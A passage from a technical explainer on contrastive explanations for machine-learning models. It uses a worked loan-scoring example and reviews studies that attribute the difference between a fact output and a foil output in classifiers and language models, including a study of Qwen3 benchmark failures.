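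Each graph covers one prompt because the researchers calculate its connections with the model's attention weights fixed at their values for that prompt. These weights can affect how much one unit influences another, and fixing them makes the remaining connections simple enough to add up. Similarly, fixing income at 3 reduces the loan model's score to 3 × savings − 2 × debt, a linear formula that is correct only for applicants with that income. A new prompt has different attention weights and activates different units, so it requires a new graph.

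The researchers also calculated connections directly from the model's weights to find ones that hold across prompts. Many of the strong connections linked units that are rarely active together, so they have little effect on real text. Accounting for how often two units are active together removes many of these connections, but the result is an average over a dataset and can hide exceptions, as an average of SHAP values can.

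Other researchers soon had open-source tools for drawing such graphs, and Anthropic later extended its method to show which units cause the model to attend to a particular token. The graphs are now easier to obtain and more complete, but each still describes a single prompt. Even for single prompts, the Anthropic researchers reported that their original graphs gave them satisfying insight only about a quarter of the time.

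## Explaining why the model chose one output rather than another

A language model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas may answer "Austin". It answers Austin rather than Sacramento because Dallas is in Texas, not California, and Austin rather than Houston because the prompt asks for a capital. Both explanations concern the same prompt and output, but they compare the output, called the *fact*, with different alternatives, called *foils*. A pointwise explanation of "Austin" has to cover both reasons, along with everything else that made the word likely, such as the grammar of the sentence.

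### Causes that make a difference

In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton considers two explanations of a famine in India. A peasant may blame the drought, while someone at the World Health Organization may blame the government for not storing enough food. Lipton thinks they are answering different questions. The drought explains why India had a famine that year rather than in other years, and the lack of reserves explains why India had one when other countries did not.

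According to Lipton, a good answer to "why P rather than Q?" cites a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q, meaning what actually happened where Q did not occur. Suppose Smith developed paresis, a brain disease caused by syphilis, and Jones did not. Smith's syphilis explains the contrast only if Jones never had syphilis.

The philosopher David Lewis had proposed a different test, in which the explanation must cite a cause of the fact that would not have caused the foil. For example, Lewis said that he visited Monash University rather than Oxford because Monash invited him. Lipton objects that if Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would no longer explain his choice, yet it would still pass Lewis's test because it would not have caused a trip to Oxford.

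Lipton admits that his condition works smoothly only when there are two actual cases to compare, like Smith and Jones. It is harder to apply when asking why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, because there is only one thermometer. A model that chooses between two outputs for one input resembles the thermometer, but it calculates a score for both the fact and the foil, so a method can compare the two calculations. Lipton also leaves open what to say when several causes differ and some work against others. Attribution methods handle this by giving each feature a positive or negative number.

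The computer scientist Tim Miller brought these ideas into research on explainable AI. His survey of more than 250 papers from philosophy and the social sciences, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), concludes that people explain events by contrast even when nobody states the alternative (the foil). "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" may mean "rather than leave it closed", "rather than the window" or "rather than Michael opening it", and listeners are good at guessing which one is meant.

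Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, gives two reasons for explaining an output by contrast with an alternative, called the foil. The foil shows what the questioner expected, and so what they don't understand. A contrast is also easier to explain than a complete set of causes. If an image classifier labels a picture "crow", a pointwise explanation might mention the beak, feathers, wings, feet and colour. Someone who asks "why not a magpie?" already knows the picture shows a bird, and needs to hear only about differences such as the magpie's white markings.

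Dennis Temple argued in 1988 that contrastive questions are not special, because "why P rather than Q?" means "why P and not Q?", which an ordinary explanation can answer. Lipton replies that this would make the choice of foil (Q) irrelevant whenever P rules out Q. Yet training at high altitude may explain why a runner beat a rival who trains at sea level, but not why the same runner beat a rival who also trains at altitude.

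### Contrastive and counterfactual explanations

Yin and Neubig (2022) distinguish contrastive from counterfactual explanations in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*. A contrastive explanation explains why the model preferred the fact to the foil for the existing input. A counterfactual explanation identifies how to change the input to make the model more likely to produce the foil. For example, the counterfactual explanation "You would have passed with savings of 2.67" identifies one sufficient change, but it does not show how the applicant's existing income, savings and debt count for or against each outcome.

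Researchers do not use "contrastive" and "counterfactual" consistently. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, call a changed input that gets a different prediction "contrastive". They reserve "counterfactual" for its stricter meaning in causal inference, where it refers to what would have happened, given everything observed, if someone had intervened on one variable.

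Comparing two outputs also differs from what SHAP does, which is to compare an input with one or more reference inputs on a single output. Miller likewise separates "why this output rather than that one?" from questions about two actual cases, such as why the lender refused one applicant and approved another.

### Attributing the difference between two scores

Suppose the lender introduces a second loan product with a harsher penalty for debt:

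*g* = income × savings − 3 × debt

The refused applicant, (3, 2, 1), scores 4 for the first product and 3 for the second. To explain why the first product scores higher, one can subtract the formulas:

*f* − *g* = (income × savings − 2 × debt) − (income × savings − 3 × debt) = debt

The shared term cancels. With an all-zero reference, the Shapley values are as follows.

| Score to explain | Income | Savings | Debt | Total |
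|---|---|---|---|---|
| First product | 3 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| Second product | 3 | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| First minus second | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Debt lowers both scores, but it alone explains why the first product scores higher. In Lipton's terms, the second formula deducts an extra point that has no counterpart in the first. An applicant who saw only the bottom row could wrongly conclude that debt helps them get the first loan.

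The result depends on the foil, so someone has to name one. If the foil is a third product scored as income − 2 × debt, this applicant gets 1 point for it. The first product's lead of 3 points then equals income × savings − income. The Shapley values are now 3 for savings and 0 for both income and debt, so savings explain the whole lead.

The model must also score both outputs for the same input on a common scale. If the lender multiplied all the second product's scores by 10, the applicant would score 30 for it. The attribution of the difference would change to (−27, −27, 28), because income and savings no longer cancel. In a classifier or language model, the logits share a scale because the softmax function compares them directly. If *z*₁ and *p*₁ are the logit and probability of the fact, and *z*₂ and *p*₂ are those of the foil, then

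*z*₁ − *z*₂ = log(*p*₁ / *p*₂)

An attribution method explains one number at a time, and this *logit difference* is the natural one to use because adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities. If a model that used a softmax to choose among loan products added 5 × income to every product's score, it would choose as before. The pointwise attribution of income would rise by 15 for this applicant, but the contrastive attribution would stay the same. A pointwise explanation of a logit can therefore include a lot of evidence that does not affect the choice.

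When a model has only one score, *f*, naming the foil does not change the explanation. Explaining why the model refused rather than approved means explaining why *f* is below the pass mark of 6. Subtracting 6, or any other constant, from *f* does not affect the attribution, so the decision and the score have the same explanation.

A test of a contrastive explanation has to measure the gap between the outputs. Setting the applicant's debt to zero raises both scores to 6, so the gap shrinks from 1 to 0, as the explanation predicts. An ordinary deletion test would measure only the first product's score, which rises from 4 to 6. The explanation would wrongly fail that test, because removing a feature with a positive attribution is expected to lower the score.

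### When a contrast is the difference between two maps

Many attribution methods are linear in the output. If *A* is such a method, then

*A*(*z*₁ − *z*₂) = *A*(*z*₁) − *A*(*z*₂)

This holds for the gradient because subtracting one output from another also subtracts their slopes. It also holds for gradient × input, occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values, as long as both calculations use the same reference inputs and perturbed copies. If two runs of KernelSHAP draw different random samples, the shared evidence may not cancel exactly.

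For these methods, a contrastive map is the difference between the two pointwise maps, so it contains no information that they lack. It is useful because this difference is hard to see by eye when the two maps look almost the same.

The shortcut fails if the software processes each map before subtracting, for example by taking the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of a token's slopes. If the loan model's three slopes belonged to one token, its gradients would be (2, 3, −2) for the first product and (2, 3, −3) for the second, with norms of 7 and 8. Subtracting the norms gives −1, but the norm of the difference, (0, 0, 1), is 1. The norm of the difference is also the same whichever output is the foil, so it cannot show which output a token supports.

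Discarding negative values causes a similar problem. If the software sets negative attributions to zero, as Grad-CAM does with its heat maps, both products' Shapley values become (3, 3, 0) and their difference is (0, 0, 0). Subtracting first and then discarding negatives gives (0, 0, 1). Subtracting two heat maps after their negative values have been removed can therefore hide the only feature that favors one output over the other.

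### The contrast inside a softmax probability

An explanation of a probability already contains contrasts, even if nobody names a foil. The softmax function gives the fact the probability

*p*₁ = exp(*z*₁) / Σₖ exp(*z*ₖ)

where the sum covers every class. Raising the fact's own logit changes this probability at a rate of *p*₁(1 − *p*₁), and raising the logit of another class *k* changes it at a rate of −*p*₁*p*ₖ. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the input is

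∇*p*₁ = *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)∇*z*₁ − Σ *p*₁*p*ₖ∇*z*ₖ, summed over the other classes

The probabilities of the other classes add up to 1 − *p*₁, so one can split the first term among them:

∇*p*₁ = Σ *p*₁*p*ₖ(∇*z*₁ − ∇*z*ₖ), summed over the other classes

The gradient of a class's softmax probability is a weighted sum of the gradients of logit differences, one for each other class. It therefore contrasts the class with all the others, and the likeliest alternatives get the most weight.

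Suppose the lender's model uses a softmax to choose among three products, which score 4, 3 and 1 for the refused applicant. Their probabilities are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. The gradient of the first product's logit is (2, 3, −2), but the gradient of its probability is about (0.02, 0.07, 0.18). The third entry, for debt, changes sign because extra debt lowers the second product's score more than the first's. Doubling the applicant's debt would lower the first product's score from 4 to 2 but raise its probability from 0.71 to 0.84.

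Explaining a logit is therefore different from explaining a probability, because the slope of a logit describes only one output's score, while the slope of a probability describes how that score changes relative to all the others. With only two classes, the sum has a single term, so the gradient of the probability is exactly proportional to the contrastive gradient. With more classes, a user who wants one specific contrast still has to name the foil. The formula applies only to slopes and to methods that multiply them, such as gradient × input. It does not cover occlusion, which can change the input so much that the weights change too.

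### Contrasts between labels

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, studied language models that sort texts into classes. In such a model, the last layer multiplies an internal vector *h* by one list of weights per class. If *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the weights for the fact and the foil, the logit difference is

*z*₁ − *z*₂ = (*w*₁ − *w*₂) · *h*

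Only the part of *h* along the direction *w*₁ − *w*₂ affects the choice between these two classes, because the perpendicular part contributes equally to both classes' scores. The method therefore projects *h* onto this direction.

To find out how much a feature matters to the contrast, the researchers removed the feature and measured

δ = *p*₁ / (*p*₁ + *p*₂) − *q*₁ / (*q*₁ + *q*₂)

where *p* stands for probabilities before the removal and *q* for those after it. Dividing by the sum leaves out all other classes. In the loan example, δ is 0.73 − 0.50 = 0.23 for debt and 0 for income and savings. Each fraction depends only on the logit difference, which the projection leaves unchanged, so δ would be the same without the projection. What makes the measurement contrastive is the named foil.

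One experiment used RoBERTa-large, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). Such models often take a shortcut by predicting entailment when the two sentences share most of their words. Removing information about word overlap had an effect of 0.433 on the choice of entailment over neutral, but only 0.006 on the choice of entailment over contradiction. A single importance score for overlap would not have shown that the shortcut mattered for one contrast and hardly at all for the other.

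In another experiment, the model assigned short biographies to 27 professions. Jacovi and colleagues removed gender information from the model's internal vector and compared every pair of professions. The largest effect, 0.804, was on the choice of paralegal over attorney, and the next largest, 0.225, was on the choice of professor over teacher. In the data, 9% of paralegals and 62% of attorneys were men.

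The size of such effects depends heavily on how the researchers remove the information. When they masked names and pronouns in the text instead, the effect for paralegal over attorney was only about 0.105. Attorney was still the foil with the largest effect, ahead of accountant at about 0.012. Other words in a biography may reveal a person's gender, and removing gender from the internal vector may also remove other information that correlates with it.

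### Contrasts between words

A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so a pointwise explanation has to account for the choice of one token over all the others at once. Yin and Neubig give the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Gradient × input usually gives the highest score to the word just before the prediction, here "from". This helps explain why the next word ends in "-ing", but not why it is "barking". An explanation of why the model chose "barking" rather than the foil "crying" highlights "dog", and with "walking" as the foil, it highlights "stop".

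They adapted three methods by replacing the logit of the predicted token with the logit difference. For erasure, which is occlusion applied to tokens, the score of token *i* becomes

[*z*₁(*x*) − *z*₁(*x* without *i*)] − [*z*₂(*x*) − *z*₂(*x* without *i*)]

They also adapted gradient × input and the L1 norm of the gradient, taking the difference before the norm.

To test these methods, Yin and Neubig used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". Grammar determines which earlier word should settle the choice, in this case "Katherine". They ranked the earlier words by attribution, scored each explanation as 1 divided by the rank of the first correct word, and averaged the scores. A perfect explanation scores 1. The table shows some results for GPT-2.

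| Choice | Average distance to the deciding word | Random scores | Gradient × input, pointwise | Gradient × input, contrastive | Erasure, pointwise | Erasure, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Katherine can't help herself/himself" | 2.9 words | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| "A sketch of lights doesn't/don't appear" | 3.9 words | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| "Tracy praises those lucky guys/guy" | 2.1 words | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
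| "Phillip was lifting this mouse/mice" | 1.0 word | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.35 |

The contrastive versions did better on average, and their advantage tended to grow as the deciding word got farther from the prediction. In the last row, where that word comes right before the prediction, they did much worse. Pointwise gradient × input tends to highlight the preceding word anyway, so its score of 0.98 there may result more from this tendency than from detecting what determined the model's choice.

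The researchers also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred, collecting 4,000 answers. The students were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation. Their accuracy rose to 64.0% with pointwise gradient × input and 65.6% with the contrastive version, and to 63.1% with pointwise erasure and 64.6% with the contrastive version. The estimated advantage of contrastive explanations was 1.5 percentage points, at the edge of statistical significance (*p* = 0.050). The difference in perceived usefulness was much larger for erasure, as the students called the contrastive version useful 65% of the time and the pointwise version 47%. The task favoured contrastive explanations because it asked about a choice between two words, and only those explanations used the model's scores for both.

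A vocabulary contains too many foils to examine one by one, so Yin and Neubig grouped foils that led to similar explanations. When the predicted word was "he", one group contained "she", "her", "hers" and "herself". The model apparently used similar evidence to choose "he" over each of them, so a single foil may be able to represent many others.

Even with a suitable foil, an attribution method can produce a poor explanation. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which GPT-2 must choose between "has" and "have" to match the subject "report". Contrastive versions of all three methods failed to highlight "report" and disagreed with one another.

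Their own method, ALTI-Logit, follows the logit difference through the network. At each layer, it calculates how much each token's internal vector adds to the difference, then divides that amount among the original words according to their share in the vector. If a word makes up half of a vector that adds 10 and a quarter of another that adds 4, it gets 5 + 1 = 6. ALTI-Logit identified "report", and it found the expected words more reliably than the older methods.

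These tests assume that the model relies on the word that grammatically determines the correct answer. Ferrando and colleagues left out two of the original sets of sentences because that assumption often failed. In "Many people have", for instance, the word labelled as evidence is "people", but a model could use "many" just as well. An explanation that highlighted "many" would score lower even if it described the model correctly.

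### How much naming a foil changes an explanation

In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) tested whether contrastive and pointwise explanations differ in practice. They trained RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5, each in three sizes, to classify texts, and explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), gradient × input and the gradient norm.

On film reviews with two labels, the contrastive and pointwise LRP scores for RoBERTa correlated at more than 0.99. One likely reason is that training with two classes pushes the logits by equal amounts in opposite directions. Each logit ends up close to the negative of the other, so their difference is roughly twice the fact's logit, and explaining either one produces almost the same map.

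With more classes, the correlation depended on the model. The next table shows the range across the three sizes of each model.

| Model | Five medical professions | Eight classes of animal |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.88–0.93 | 0.97–0.99 |
| GPT-2 | 0.74–0.78 | 0.70–0.86 |
| T5 | 0.38–0.62 | 0.54–0.79 |

T5 writes its answer as text, so it chooses its label from a whole vocabulary, whereas the researchers gave the other two models a final layer with one output per class. This fits Yin and Neubig's argument that contrasts are more useful when there are many possible outputs. The two kinds of explanation were also more similar when the model was more certain, especially for RoBERTa. Naming a foil therefore seems to matter most for close decisions, which people are also likely to question.

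Eberle and colleagues also collected human explanations for 100 biographies. Some annotators highlighted the words that showed why a person was, for example, a surgeon, and others highlighted those that showed why the person was a surgeon rather than a physician. The second, contrastive group marked about half as many words, an average of 4 instead of 8. In one biography, they left out "medical degree", which a physician would also have. But annotators agreed about as much between groups as within them, and the model's contrastive explanations were no closer to the human ones than its pointwise explanations were.

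The researchers conclude that people do not necessarily explain by contrast, contrary to a common reading of Miller. The evidence against Miller is limited, because highlighting words after seeing the label is a narrow kind of explanation, and annotators who weren't given a foil may have imagined one. The shorter highlights even support his point that a foil lets people leave things out. The study provides stronger evidence about models, suggesting that a contrastive explanation may look much like the pointwise one when a classifier has a few distinct labels. Eberle and colleagues acknowledge that tasks with hundreds of similar labels could give different results.

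### Contrastive saliency maps

For images, *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) classifies the questions a heat map can answer by *reference frame* and *granularity*. The reference frame is pointwise (why husky?) or contrastive (why husky rather than shih-tzu?), and the granularity is a single class, such as husky, or a group, such as dogs. A patch of fur may help to distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but not a dog from a cat, so a heat map is hard to interpret without knowing which question it answers.

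They propose four metrics, each for a different type of question. To compute each metric, they black out the most highlighted 10% of pixels, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and average a score over these steps.

| Metric | Example question | Result that earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Contrastivity Score (CCS) | Why a sports car and not a convertible? | After deletion of the evidence for a convertible, "sports car" has a large lead |
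| Class Group Contrastivity (CGC) | Why a sports car and not another car? | "Sports car" becomes less likely and other cars more likely |
| Pointwise Group Score (PGS) | Why a car? | Cars become less likely on average |
| Contrastive Group Score (CGS) | Why a car and not a truck? | Cars become less likely and trucks more likely |

CCS works in reverse. The software computes a map of why the image might show the foil *B* rather than the predicted class *A*, deletes the pixels it highlights, and calculates

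CCS = average of [*p*_A(altered image) − *p*_B(altered image)]

For a linear method, this reverse map is simply the original contrastive map with its signs flipped.

Using probabilities instead of logits makes the score sensitive to other classes. Suppose *A* and *B* have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and blacking out some pixels shifts most of the probability to a third class, leaving *A* and *B* with 0.06 and 0.03. The gap falls from 0.3 to 0.03, although *A* is still twice as likely as *B* and the logit difference has not changed. Jacovi and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing by the combined probability of the fact and the foil.

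Elisha and colleagues tested ten explanation methods on four image networks and three datasets, adapting the methods to each question where necessary. Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA), which extends integrated gradients to several network layers, ranked first throughout. With ResNet-50 and ImageNet photographs, its CCS was 25.1, compared with 22.6 for Grad-CAM, 15.9 for SHAP and 13.5 for integrated gradients.

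Three members of the team had helped develop IIA. IIA came third on an older contrastive metric called CDROP, which the team interprets as a sign that CDROP is flawed. The result could also mean that the new metrics favour the kind of map IIA produces. The team also concludes that groups are easier to explain than single classes, because scores were higher on PGS and CGS than on the other two metrics. But the four metrics measure different changes, so their raw scores are weak evidence for that conclusion.

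The main results compare methods with one another, not contrastive maps with pointwise ones, so they don't show how much a user would gain by replacing an ordinary Grad-CAM map with a contrastive one. The evaluation did not involve users, so it also provides no evidence that people understand contrastive maps better.

### Contrasts between concepts

A contrastive heat map shows where the relevant pixels are, but a person still has to work out what they depict. In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) attribute the logit difference to concepts instead. For each class, their software breaks down a network's internal values for many images into ten recurring patterns, without using labels for the patterns. It then measures how strongly each pattern is present in an image and uses integrated gradients, with "no concepts present" as the reference, to divide the logit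 difference among the patterns.

Each concept's score is the sum of two parts:

contrastive importance = effect on the fact's logit − effect on the foil's logit

Reporting both parts of each score prevents misunderstanding in the loan example. Debt's score of +1 is −2 − (−3), so debt lowers both products' scores but lowers the second more. Income's score of 0 is 3 − 3, so income raises both equally. Without the two parts, income would look the same as a feature that neither formula uses.

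Visser and colleagues illustrate the method with beagles and English foxhounds, which their network often confuses. One concept that was important for recognising beagles in general contributed much less to telling them apart from foxhounds. Another, found in images of beagles, favoured "foxhound" in this comparison. Several strongly supported both breeds, so their contributions largely cancelled out. When the comparison was with the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with beagles less often, more of the concepts clearly favoured "beagle".

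To test the scores, the researchers removed the two highest-ranked concepts from the network's internal values for 202 pairs of classes. This moved the logit difference in the predicted direction more than removing random concepts did. They also compared the method with ordinary concept importance, which ranks concepts for one class at a time. The contrastive ranking had the clearest advantage for concepts that favoured the foil, as expected, since ordinary importance is not designed to find them.

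A further experiment examined whether these concepts affected only the choice between the two classes. To compare a whole group with everything outside it, Visser and colleagues gave each group *S* a single score on the logit scale:

*Z*_S = log Σ exp(*z*ₖ), summed over the classes in *S*

The difference between two such scores is the logarithm of the ratio of the groups' total probabilities, so it extends the logit difference to questions like "why a dog rather than anything else?" Removing the top concepts for beagle against foxhound also noticeably changed the network's preference for dogs over other things, so even the concepts that best separated the two breeds contained evidence common to both.

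The method can also miss evidence for the foil. In the experiments, the ten concepts came only from images of the target class, so a feature typical of foxhounds but rare in beagles might have no concept of its own. The researchers suggest using one set of concepts for all classes, which sparse autoencoders could provide.

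## How often a usable contrast exists: a study of language model failures

In most experiments on contrastive explanation, the foil is easy to find. A classifier has a fixed list of other classes, and Yin and Neubig used sentences in which grammar allowed one word and ruled out another. When a language model fails an ordinary task, researchers first have to find the token where the answer went wrong, then a token that would have been right in its place to serve as the foil. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* attempted this for 926 failures on four widely used benchmarks and succeeded for about one in five.

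The failures came from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a ban on commas. MATH contains mathematics problems, and EvalPlus contains programming tasks. In GAIA2, the model acts as an agent that uses simulated apps. GAIA2 inputs averaged more than 12,000 tokens, compared with fewer than 200 on each of the other benchmarks.

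### Three conditions for a usable pair

The models always wrote the token with the highest logit, so a wrong token had outscored every alternative. The researchers used four language models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, to find the first wrong token in an answer. If at least two agreed, a person checked the result. The first error matters because later ones may follow from it. If a calculation continues correctly from a wrong digit, an explanation of its last line would miss the mistake.

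This condition excludes failures without a clear starting point, and it still leaves some doubt about the exact position. On three benchmarks (the agreement tables leave out GAIA2), at least two of the four models chose the same token for 56–74% of failures, and tokens within three positions of each other for 87–89%. A three-token margin is generous, because moving by a single position changes which choice the attribution explains.

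Replacing the wrong token with the alternative had to put the answer back on a correct path. The researchers looked for an alternative among the failing model's ten highest-ranked tokens, then among the top ten of a stronger model from the same family, and finally chose one by hand. If the answer recovers after the replacement, that is evidence that the choice between the two tokens decided the outcome. This condition excludes failures where the model would have gone wrong anyway, so the remaining cases are mostly near misses rather than tasks beyond the model's ability. An alternative from a stronger model or a person may never have been a likely choice for the failing model.

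Finally, the wrong token's logit had to exceed the alternative's by more than 1, making the wrong token at least 2.7 times as likely. Running a model at lower numerical precision can shift this gap by about 0.5, so a smaller gap might be an artefact. But this condition excludes close decisions, and Eberle and colleagues found that contrastive and pointwise explanations differed most when a classifier was uncertain.

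| Result | IFEval | GAIA2 | MATH | EvalPlus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures examined | 265 | 300 | 91 | 270 |
| Usable pair | 20.8% | 17.0% | 40.7% | 19.6% |
| Output never ended | 17.3% | 12% | 6.7% | 0% |
| No identifiable first wrong token | 0% | 5% | 6.7% | 43.3% |
| No suitable alternative | 67.3% | 68% | 37.7% | 36.8% |
| Logit gap too small | 1.9% | 0% | 13.3% | 0% |

In total, about 196 failures, or 21%, had a usable pair. The most common obstacle overall was the lack of a suitable alternative, which ruled out roughly 56% of all failures. For code, the most common obstacle was finding the first wrong token, possibly because programs often fail by leaving something out, such as a special case. The percentages for each benchmark add up to between 99.7% and 107.3%, so the breakdown by reason for exclusion is only approximate.

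### An answer without commas

One IFEval prompt asked for a Shakespearean travel plan for Japan without any commas. Qwen3-0.6B began "In the land of thy golden halls" and then wrote a comma. The researchers compared the comma with an alternative token, "and", by attributing the comma's logit minus the logit of "and". They used AttnLRP, which passes a score back through the network to the input. Tokens with positive scores favoured the comma, and those with negative scores favoured "and".

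The word "commas" in the instruction got a clearly negative score in Qwen3-4B but not in the small model. The researchers call the small model's failure *underweighting* a relevant token. But in an appendix, they report that AttnLRP gave high importance to "commas" and "not allowed", while the plain gradient highlighted "Japan" and "Shakespearean". The lack of a negative score and the high AttnLRP importance would both hold if the word "commas" made the small model more likely to write a comma.

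The input for this choice also includes the words the model had already written. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) warns against reading such a heat map as if it covered only the prompt.

A heat map shows only what influenced a choice, so a person has to decide what should have influenced it. In the loan example, the first product outscores the second because its formula deducts 2 points per unit of debt, while the second's deducts 3. If the second product should have scored higher, either the first formula penalises debt too little or the second penalises it too much, and the attribution is the same in both cases.

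The researchers also found cases of *overweighting* an irrelevant token. One coding task asked for the even digits between *a* and *b*. An example in the task put the larger number first, so a correct loop has to start from the smaller number. Qwen3-0.6B started it from *a*, and the characters "(a" in the prompt contributed strongly to that choice. They had much less influence in Qwen3-8B.

Underweighting was the dominant pattern on all four benchmarks, partly because of how the cases were selected. The wrong token had outscored the right one in every case, so the evidence for the right token was too weak by comparison.

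An appendix covers 57 cases from IFEval, EvalPlus and MATH. In 34 of them, the heat map was enough to reveal a pattern. If the same share held for all usable pairs, heat maps would explain about one in eight of the original failures. The appendix describes the 57 as all the clean cases from these benchmarks, although the published rates imply that there should be about 145.

### Failures that the heat maps did not explain

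For the remaining cases, the researchers drew graphs of how relevance moved between tokens from layer to layer. Unlike Anthropic's attribution graphs, these don't need a substitute model, and they remain practical for long prompts. But they are coarser, because they use a single total for each token at each layer.

One prompt instructed Qwen3-0.6B to repeat a request for names for a tonic, then answer it in double angle brackets. The model repeated the request correctly but then wrote "First" instead of opening the brackets. "First" also follows the request in the prompt, so the model had probably just continued copying. The heat map showed substantial evidence for the brackets, but the logit gap was 5.25, which makes "First" about 190 times as likely as the brackets. In the graph, the brackets moved ahead at layer 16 of 28, and "First" overtook them in later layers. This narrows down where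 the wrong token moved ahead, but doesn't explain why the later layers favoured it.

Mathematics had the highest share of usable pairs but also many failures that neither heat maps nor graphs explained. In the first round of labelling, only 5 of 16 mathematics cases went on to be classified by failure pattern, compared with 18 of 21 from IFEval. In one unexplained case, the model should have continued (1.0175)²⁰ ≈ 1.4 with the digit 1 but wrote 0. The input contained all the necessary numbers, so the error was in the calculation. A high score for one of those numbers would not show which step went wrong.

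In another mathematics case, the model's preference for the wrong token came overwhelmingly from internal biases, above all from the special token that marks the beginning of the text. Such tokens often get very large scores, so the researchers grey them out in heat maps, which makes this kind of failure easy to miss.

The researchers also tried to sort 23 graphs into types of failure. Grouping the graphs by how relevance built up across the layers gave three clusters, but grouping them by where the relevance came from gave completely different clusters. Neither grouping offers an obvious way to classify failures automatically.

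### Larger models and later stages of training

The researchers ran Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on the IFEval failures of the 0.6-billion-parameter model. In most cases the larger models gave the right token the higher logit, and the instruction's total score, which had not been negative in the smallest model, became clearly negative. Where the larger models still failed, the scores hardly changed with size.

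Saved versions of another model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, showed a similar trend during training. The scores fell most between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers. Most of that drop was in the scores for the task description and the answer so far, while the instruction's score fell more steadily. Training on preferences between answers lowered the scores further, and reinforcement learning had a smaller effect.

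The researchers conclude that larger models genuinely improve instead of exploiting superficial cues. Their evidence is weaker than it looks because they chose cases that the smallest model or the earliest version had failed, and almost any other model would do better on those on average. Attributions also tend to rise and fall with the logit difference. The more informative finding is that the instruction's score changed along with the others as the models grew.

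### Masking the highest-ranked tokens

In the masking test on 60 failures, AttnLRP had to mask fewer than two tokens on average, while the plain gradient had to mask 3.7 and failed in two cases. The test counts a failure as fixed if the wrong token is no longer the model's first choice, even if a different wrong token replaces it. It also doesn't compare the methods with a random ranking, so it doesn't show how often masking two random tokens would have the same effect.

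The researchers suggest using heat maps to find which words in a prompt to rewrite. Masking can confirm that a word matters, but the user still has to find a better wording and test it.

### Reading the heat maps by hand

Two people independently sorted the heat maps into three failure patterns. At first they agreed on 39% of the IFEval cases, 40% of the MATH cases and 58% of the EvalPlus cases. After discussing the definitions, they agreed on 83% of cases, but they measured this on only 24, all from EvalPlus. The study's software, Microsoft's *Debug-XAI*, is public but comes without data, prompts or model outputs, so other researchers cannot easily check the classifications.

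### Looser alternatives

Accepting alternatives that don't lead to a correct answer would make many more failures usable, perhaps as many as three quarters. To see how this would affect the explanations, the researchers tried three more alternatives for each of 12 failures. On average, 7.5 of the ten tokens that most favoured the wrong output stayed the same. The researchers think this suggests that the requirement for a correct answer could be loosened.

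However, the wrong token was the same in every comparison, so much of the evidence for it should stay the same. A new alternative is more likely to change which tokens count against the wrong output, and the test did not measure those. The overlap could also mean that naming any alternative made little difference, but the study did not check this by comparing its contrastive heat maps with pointwise ones.

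### Failures that do not depend on one token

The researchers turned reasoning off on every benchmark except GAIA2, because models that reason before answering can make a mistake and later correct it. When they turned it on for 21 IFEval cases, 16 kept the same labels, four needed a different pair of tokens and one produced endless output.

In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for decisive tokens in mathematical reasoning without asking anyone to identify an error. After each token of an answer, they had the model complete the answer 64 times and measured how often it reached the correct result. They call a token a *cliff token* if this success rate drops by at least 18 percentage points once the model writes it. For Llama-3.1-8B on one set of school mathematics problems, restarting a wrong answer just before its first cliff token led to a correct result 60% of the time,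 compared with 23% when restarting just after it.

The decisive token sometimes differed from the visible mistake. In one answer, the success rate fell from 69% to 34% at one token and from 44% to 16% at another, and neither token was the arithmetic error. The rate recovered to 80% after the model wrote "But wait" and began to correct its work. Of 358 answers with a cliff token, 47% had more than one and 32% still ended correctly. *Critical Tokens Matter* (2024) had already found, in 100 wrong answers, that decisive tokens sometimes differed from the errors people marked. An explanation of the first visible error may therefore miss the token that made failure likely.

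Ko and colleagues' method took about 4,047 GPU-hours for 1,610 answers. It also finds nothing when a problem is too hard for the model, because the success rate is near zero from the start. Such failures are unlikely to have an alternative token that leads to recovery.

*Thought Anchors* (2025) applies a similar test to whole sentences by comparing the final answers of 100 continuations that include a sentence with those of 100 that replace it. Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered earlier work had more effect than those that recalled facts or calculated. But a model may express the same idea again later, which would hide the effect of removing it, so *Thought Branches* (2025) uses continuations in which the model never repeats the idea. These methods measure how a reasoning step affects the answer, but they do not identify which words in the prompt led the model to choose that step.

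### Contrasts between words and whole answers

If two possible outputs *A* and *B* have several tokens each, a method can attribute the difference between their log-probabilities:

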